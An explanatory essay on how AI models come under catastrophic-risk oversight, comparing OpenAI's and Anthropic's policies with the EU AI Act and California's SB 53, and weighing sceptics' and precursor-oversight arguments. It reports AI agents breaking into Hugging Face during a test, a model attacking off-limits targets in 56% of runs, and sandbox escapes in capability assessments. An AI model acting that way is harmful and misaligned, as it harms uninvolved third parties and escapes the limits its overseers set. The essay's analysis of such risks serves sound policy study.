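# Who decides whether an AI model falls under catastrophic-risk oversight

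## How a model comes under oversight

Most AI models never face a special check for catastrophic risk. American state laws on the subject define this roughly as a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Stricter rules apply only to a small group of the most advanced models, so somebody has to decide which models belong to that group. The decision affects which safeguards the developer must build and, in some cases, whether training may continue.

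An oversight body is any group with the power to review, set conditions on or stop work on a model because of catastrophic risk. Some of these bodies sit inside companies. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. Outside the companies, the European Commission regulates through its AI Office, which enforces the parts of the EU AI Act that deal with the most capable general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models, often before release, but developers give it access voluntarily and it cannot block a launch.

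Each body has a remit, the set of models and activities it may review. Remits differ partly because bodies define catastrophe differently. OpenAI reserves its Preparedness Framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic" refers to things like existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Both thresholds are far higher than the 50 deaths specified in California's law. OpenAI therefore keeps a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the lower statutory figures. A model can fall under California's law without falling under the strictest tier of its maker's own policy.

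### From trigger to appeal

A model comes under oversight in steps. An event obliges someone to examine it (the trigger), someone measures it, and someone decides whether it falls within the remit or in a particular risk tier (the classification). That decision creates duties and may or may not be open to challenge.

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger level that the company's existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and any internal-only agent that substantially advances what AI can do. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also produce an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Under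 both companies' triggers, someone at the company has to think a model might be dangerous before the full assessment begins. In doubtful cases at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

Laws tend to start from a number instead, usually the amount of training computation: all the arithmetic that went into producing the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is

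training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵. The compute threshold in the EU AI Act, 10²⁵, falls between them, while California's, 10²⁶, is above both.

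A developer can calculate how much computation training will take before it starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. This makes computation a convenient measure, but it is only a stand-in for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to keep the ability to change both the threshold figure and the metric itself.

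Company policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are described abilities that move a model into a stricter tier. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers ("zero-days") in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

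OpenAI first measures a model's abilities with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that counts as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts attacking the model or a trial in a biology laboratory. Testers are supposed to use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would get as close to that setup as possible. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

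When considering how to classify a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's scores with everything else the group knows. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on what to do. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through the whole process within weeks. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model; it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious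 flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level.

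Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

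In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical tier, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that tier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewrite was still under way. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition. Outside testers took part in some of the work, but OpenAI made every decision, from choosing the tests to finding the safeguards good enough.

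Under the EU AI Act, the developer measures and reports its own computation, but the Commission decides whether the model is covered, and the EU's courts can hear a challenge. A company can also let outsiders do the measuring and still make the decision itself. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes independent auditors with deep access to confidential information, on the grounds that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Anthropic has gone some way in this direction by planning for external reviewers to publish comments on its Risk Reports, although its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third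 parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is adequate.

### Model, system and version

These decisions depend on knowing whether the thing being classified is a model, a system or a later version, which isn't always obvious. A model is the trained network, essentially a very large file of parameters. People use a system, which combines the model with its instructions, its tools (such as a web browser or a program for running code), and any filters and monitors. A later version is the model after more training, or after its maker has compressed it to make it smaller and cheaper.

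The same model can be dangerous in one system and not in another. OpenAI's Critical threshold for zero-days concerns a "tool-augmented" model, so the tools are part of the assessment. Safeguards matter too. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs, but OpenAI ran it without the protections that surround the model in normal use, so the figure reflects the model's behavior more than the product's. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor judges the whole system from one component. In their account, risk arises from software, hardware and a company's governance together.

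They also point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model and its surroundings keep changing. Rules need to specify how to tell when a change is big enough to reopen the question. When OpenAI derives a model from one below its High threshold, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures unless it has reason to believe that the model's capability has risen significantly.

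### The two errors

A classification can go wrong by leaving out a dangerous model or including a harmless one. OpenAI says it wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", statistical terms that correspond to these two mistakes. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the process catches, and precision is the share of the models it catches that are dangerous. Suppose 4 out of 20 models are dangerous, and an oversight body includes 6, of which 3 are dangerous. Its recall is 75% because it missed one dangerous model, and its precision is 50% because it subjected three harmless models to unnecessary requirements. With a given test, moving the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other.

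The two possible mistakes harm different people. When a dangerous model escapes oversight, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed when another company's test went wrong, whether or not anyone had misclassified the models involved. When a harmless model is placed under oversight, its developer faces delay and extra work, which are hardest on small firms, and its users are affected too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. That disruption may be justified for a Critical model, but the same restrictions on a harmless model would cause it with no safety benefit.

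There is a textbook way to set the line. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Taking the model in is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the body should oversee any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI follows the same logic, without the numbers, when it treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule that out. But nobody knows *p* or *L* with any confidence. Whoever decides also rarely bears the full harm of both errors. A developer bears all of its own delay but only part of the damage to strangers, while a regulator may be blamed for a disaster but hardly affected by the delay.

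### Four sets of rules

The table shows who does what under two company policies and two laws. SB 53 is California's law on transparency in frontier AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors.

| Rules | Trigger | Who measures | Who rules | Who can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A launch or update with a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold | OpenAI; outside testers when it sees a need | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or delegate has the final say | The board can reverse a decision; staff can raise concerns; no outside appeal |
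| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | A report every 3–6 months, plus significantly more capable or riskier models in between | Anthropic; outside parties where appropriate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can call for external review; reviewers can disagree publicly but not overrule |
| EU AI Act (as adopted in 2024) | Over 10²⁵ training FLOP, or a Commission decision on other criteria | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluations | The European Commission | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and can go to court |
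| California's SB 53 (as signed in 2025) | Over 10²⁶ training operations; more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | The statute's own definition; no agency designates models | The developer, in court, if the attorney general sues |

People who accept the need for catastrophic-risk oversight still disagree about whether any model now in use is dangerous enough, or close enough to one that would be, to fall under it. They also disagree about how to decide. The main options are to let the developer judge, to set a numerical threshold in law, or to give the decision to an outside authority.

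## The case that present models are not yet the dangerous ones

Critics of catastrophic-risk oversight tend to argue that today's AI models are not dangerous enough to need it. Few say that no model ever could be. Their reasons differ. Some think the danger belongs to a kind of machine that nobody has built. Others think a new model adds little to what people can already do with a search engine. Still others would rather control what people do with models than the models themselves, or expect that rules written this early will fit badly and help the biggest companies. Evidence against one of these claims often does not refute the others, and only some of them imply that nobody needs to decide whether present models need oversight.

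### A danger that belongs to later systems

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report). He said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already gathered. He also said that it does not understand the physical world well enough, and that this will require a new kind of system that can predict what happens next. He expects progress to come gradually across many fields and does not expect a superhuman system to appear overnight.

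This argument keeps present models outside an overseer's remit only if catastrophe requires abilities that language models lack and that more training or better tools would not give them. A language model would refute the argument by causing mass harm, or by showing in a realistic test that it could, regardless of what it understood.

LeCun's exception for software is important because the evidence of danger is clearest there. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical tier for hacking, which did not require an understanding of the physical world.

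LeCun also told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He called their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, "leaky and horribly designed", and such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right about the sandboxes, but a weaker model would probably have stayed inside them, so the model's ability was part of the cause. And if one engineering mistake lets a company's agents break into another company, somebody has good reason to check the engineering. In Seoul LeCun said that AI development, given proper safety standards, is safer than building jets. Aviation regulators certify a new jet before it carries passengers, so his comparison may support outside review of AI models more than he intended.

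Some of the firmest denials concern human extinction, a much higher threshold than any law sets. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as seeing "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds of AI causing extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

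Taken at face value, Ng's figure implies about 800 expected deaths in a century (8 billion people times one in 10 million), which would not justify much regulation. But it counts only extinction, and California's law starts at 50 deaths. Huang's 0% is odder, since no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) compares the warnings with failed prophecies such as the supposed Mayan apocalypse of 2012. Those failures are a reason to distrust people who predict doom, but they are not evidence about what a particular model can do in a test.

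### What a model adds

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model brings, compared with what people could do without it. A chatbot that describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia describes it too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method for judging open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An assessor should:

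1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much risk exists without open models;
3. describe the defences already in place;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats ranging from scam emails to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had made the world more dangerous, not that the six were wrong.

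They also worked through two cases. For fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk, because users could adapt a model to depict a specific person and defences were weak. For the automated search for software flaws, they judged the added risk low. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. Because the method can also find that present models add considerable risk, it is more useful than a general feeling that people are exaggerating.

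The finding on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 the last assumption looked doubtful, even to some sceptics. In June Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a significant step forward" in finding vulnerabilities automatically. He expects defenders to win in the long run, because they can patch what they find. But he called it "a legitimate risk" that, until then, attackers with the resources of a state might exploit flaws that defenders have not had the means to fix.

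The 2024 finding also covered only the search for flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that writing malware was a separate threat needing its own analysis. Astra's ExploitBench score concerns building attacks, a different skill from spotting flaws. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* goes further and treats it as untenable, after Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber, to doubt that models have dangerous capabilities relevant to national security. That seems fair as a claim about capability, but marginal risk also depends on what attackers could do with other tools and how well defenders respond, neither of which a test score measures.

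The sceptics have a better case in biology, where a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain for novices from mid-2025 models. But Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, mentions a September report in which Anthropic described criminals and state-backed groups using its models to design bombs and pathogens. The marginal risk depends on how far those groups would have got without the models.

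The method's designers acknowledge its limits. It covers deliberate misuse but not AI takeover scenarios. It cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of, and it provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

### Regulating uses instead of models

A tool that finds software flaws is useful to both security teams and attackers, and often nothing in a request shows which of them is making it. This is one reason to regulate what people do rather than the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the fullest version of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They mean "normal" as a description of present AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

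Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how slowly technology spreads. A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates the stages: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which has barely begun. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect slow effects on jobs, but a bad reason to expect slow harm from attackers, who don't have to wait for institutions to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and base their view of misuse on an argument about defence instead.

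Kapoor and Narayanan make that argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted their economics but thought the dangers from hacking and biology justified keeping some models off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Each of these features raises the standard of justification for a measure but does not rule it out.

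They would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. To protect against hacking, they want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the kind of testing that technology companies already pay for.

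Kapoor and Narayanan think controlling the models would work badly. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights, and might then control where researchers can move. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

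This argument holds only if defences improve before serious harm occurs and the law can reach the user responsible. An attack that spread faster than hospitals could patch their systems would be strong evidence against it. So would harm without a malicious user, and the Hugging Face break-in was close to such a case. A defender of the argument could still call for the law to regulate OpenAI's use of its agents, but in such a case that would be much the same as overseeing the model.

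There has also been less progress on resilience than the argument requires. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it "underwhelming", and in the spring of 2026 they could point to no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support. They conclude that ordinary policymaking needs fixing, and they expect governments that don't fix it to end up with harsher and less effective controls. That is a fair reply about what governments should do, but it doesn't help much with a model that is ready for release now, while the hospitals are still unprotected.

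David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, reaches a similar position by relying on liability law. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his view that safety is the developers' job and that the alarm "is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, under which injured people can sue a manufacturer, to discipline the companies. European law is moving the same way. From 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove negligence. A known weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters catastrophes less effectively than smaller harms. Ng objects to "unreasonable types of liability"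 for developers when other people misuse their models, so the sceptics do not agree on this alternative.

### Early rules and who gains from them

The objection that regulation is premature would apply even if some present models were dangerous. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warns that definitions in current bills may not fit later models, which are likely to differ in capability and reliability. He wants laws to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless lawmakers renew them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also cautioned against drawing lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect".

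Sacks made a more specific version of the complaint on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models. Smaller developers would then face rules meant for frontier developers, and compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost $2 million a year regardless of company size, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% at one with $10 million.

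The arithmetic is sound, but lawmakers can draft laws that avoid the problem. California's SB 53 does so with a revenue test, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Frazier notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them, and evidence of what they spend would help settle the matter. Thresholds do become outdated, but that is a better reason to make rules adjustable, as California's expert report recommended, than to have none.

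Critics who make this complaint often also allege regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Ng told the Senate forum in 2023 that large companies were stoking fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) repeats the charge and includes open-weight developers among those harmed. When OpenAI and Anthropic talked of slowing down together in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also accused them of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. A company could indeed gain a lot from official approval that protected it in court.

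The suspicion that companies benefit from their own warnings deserves attention, particularly where they draft the rules. But it is very weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous, because a company can profit from a true warning. People who play down the danger have interests too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, points to Sacks's extensive AI investments. Huang sells AI chips, and LeCun's new company is betting on a different kind of AI. Barrett distrusts the chief executives' warnings as much as Ng does, but for a different reason: the executives talk as though they were passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent.

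The draft federal bill is modest evidence against the capture theory, which holds that such laws are written to protect incumbents. It would have imposed audits and penalties on the largest developers and spared the small ones, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits. Details such as who licenses the auditors could still favour incumbents.

### Who rejects the line and who would move it

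Most of these critics accept some form of oversight when they get down to particulars.

| Who | Would accept | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Safety standards for AI development | Slowing development down |
| Ng | Voluntary sharing of frontier models with the government; more work on cyber defence | Burdensome duties on developers |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Voluntary testing before release, done well; transparency and auditing rules | Licensing of models; restrictions on open weights |
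| Sacks | Product liability; companies slowing down by choice | Approval before release; a 10²⁵ threshold |
| Frazier | Intervention against proven risks at the frontier | Treating ordinary AI like the most powerful kind |

Huang puts the chance of doomsday at 0%, which would leave no doomsday risk to oversee. Sacks's preference for liability comes closest to rejecting classification altogether, because a court would rule on harm after it happened and nobody would need to classify the model beforehand. His objection to the 10²⁵ threshold, by contrast, is about where to draw the line, and a higher number would answer much of it.

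In June, Ng accepted President Trump's executive order, calling it "a reasonable compromise". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the order as a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access. Ng is still contemptuous of talk of extinction, but he has softened his position on hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Both positions depend on someone deciding which models are worth testing, and that decision is a classification even if it carries no penalty.

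Frazier sets the highest threshold of these. He borrows Amodei's definition of "Powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and calls everything below it "Boring AI". This definition is a poor boundary for catastrophic risk, because a model could be very good at hacking and still count as boring if it were mediocre at biology. His other condition, proven risk at the frontier, could cover such a model, depending on how much proof he requires.

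### Saying it again for the next model

The claim that models are "not yet" dangerous is easy to repeat because each version of the argument relies on a standard that can shift. If dangerous AI is defined as unlike current models, each new ability counts as something ordinary models can do. There is always another practical step between a model's answer and a disaster. And a technology that keeps changing can always be called too new for fixed rules.

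A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 100 people could carry out a certain attack without AI, and each generation of models raises that number by 20%. An assessor who compares each model with the one before will report a 20% increase every time, but after ten generations 619 people can carry out the attack. The previous model may be the right comparison when deciding whether to release one more model, especially if the previous model's weights are public and nobody can recall them. Deciding whether such models need an oversight body at all requires a comparison with the original 100. People who argue about marginal risk often don't say which question they are answering.

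The chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of models. If each of 20 new models has an independent 2% chance of being dangerous, and someone clears them all, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. A record of 19 harmless releases is only weak evidence that the twentieth is safe if it is more capable than the others.

The judgment that a model is not yet dangerous may be correct for nineteen models in a row. It matters whether whoever makes that judgment said in advance what evidence would change it, and then looked for that evidence each time. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to do this in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which aimed to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. OpenAI did it by writing down a threshold for its Critical level and, in effect, judging that each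 model before Astra had not yet reached it.

How much warning the harm would give also matters. If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, and if early damage is small and visible, people can wait for it and correct course. Waiting is much riskier with an open-weight release, because the model will be on thousands of computers by the time evidence of harm appears.

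## The case for overseeing present models as precursors

Some people want oversight of present models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous. They treat these models as precursors, meaning models close enough to a dangerous one, or useful enough in building one, to deserve review for that reason. Waiting for early damage before acting works only if the damage starts small and leaves time to respond, and they doubt that it will. A precursor may be harmless in itself, so a reassuring test result doesn't settle whether it needs oversight.

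The arguments for overseeing present models as precursors concern how long safeguards take to build, how suddenly abilities can rise, how models help build their successors, and how much more capability people can get from a model after its release.

### Safeguards take time to build

Suppose good safeguards take 12 months to build and a dangerous model could arrive in 10. Safeguards started today could be two months late, and waiting for the dangerous model before starting would make them a year late.

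Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives his forecasts as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he thinks fixing security at the leading AI companies would take at least months, possibly six to 12 months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

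In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task the model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites METR's finding that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At the slower rate, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, but the trend matters at least for hacking, because a sustained cyberattack is a long software task.

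This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't justify every kind of restriction on present models. For example, a testing institute can train its staff on a model without having the power to block it. The argument is strongest for safeguards that would help whatever the danger turned out to be, such as protection against theft and legal authority to demand information. It is weaker for detailed rules, which may fit the wrong danger if lawmakers write them too soon.

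### Jumps between assessments

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March thought that was much too conservative. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come three to six months apart, so a change of this size could happen between two of them.

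The measurement is imprecise, though. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, because its test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, there was hardly any jump. But an assessor who cannot tell a five-hour model from a 66-hour one would also miss a real jump. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

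The board game Go is an older example. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, recall that within a year AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as many times as its developers want. Hacking shares some of these features, because a computer can check at once whether an attack worked, but making a pathogen doesn't, because someone has to test the result in a laboratory.

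Forecasters have not predicted jumps in AI capability well. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

If jumps in capability are likely, an oversight body should reassess models when something changes as well as on fixed dates. Anthropic's policy provides for this with extra analysis for significantly more capable models, but someone at the company has to notice the jump first. Keeping models just below the threshold for oversight under light review would give a second set of people a chance to notice it.

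### Models that help to build the next one

A model that poses no threat outside the company that built it can still shorten the time until a dangerous one exists. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying employee surveys, computing and staffing figures, and performance data on released and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and growth in training computation did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

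The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

Even so, such an acceleration worsens the shortage of time. If progress doubles in speed, a model that developers would have built in 12 months arrives in six, while Congress and the people securing the servers work no faster than before.

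METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to describing a precursor. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An oversight body that considered only present danger would not have overseen them.

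Oversight of precursors needs a cut-off, because chips, programming languages and search engines also help to build AI. Anthropic has at least written one down. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as actual or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs. In its filing for a share listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that it already has.

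### Getting more out of the same model

A model's abilities can grow after its training ends. Its users can connect it to better tools, write better instructions, or let it try more often. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a working attack on each attempt. A tester who allows ten attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing one succeed. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model has a more than 99% chance, if the attempts are independent and a program can recognise success.

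Testers may use very different amounts of computation from other people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computation than the public does, and so can do much more with the same AI. The figure is rough, but a company that tried could plainly get more out of a model than ordinary use reveals.

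More attempts may not help if a model lacks some piece of knowledge altogether, because the attempts will tend to fail together. In that case, the calculation above is far too pessimistic. Developers can also respond to a discovery by restricting a model they host, but not once they have published its parameters. The argument is therefore much stronger for reviewing open-weight models before release than for restricting hosted ones.

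### How small a chance is enough

The rule for weighing the two errors shows how all this can justify oversight of a model that is probably harmless. With *p* as the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* as the loss from missing a dangerous one and *C* as the cost of a needless inclusion, the oversight body should take the model in when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the loss is $1 billion, California's figure for a catastrophe, and a needless round of testing and delay costs $20 million, then *L* is 50 times *C* and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. With these figures, the body should oversee even a model that has a 97% chance of being harmless, because the remaining 3% is above the threshold.

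The result depends heavily on what inclusion involves. With the loss held at $1 billion, and with made-up but not absurd costs:

| What inclusion requires | Cost if needless | Worth it when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the model and reporting basic facts | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| Outside testing and a delay | $20 million | 2% |
| A long halt | $1 billion | 50% |

These figures assume that oversight prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share *e*, the threshold rises to *C* / (*C* + *eL*). Testing that prevents a fifth of the loss is worth its cost only above about 9%. Registration is cheaper, but if it prevents only a thousandth of the loss, its threshold is also about 9%.

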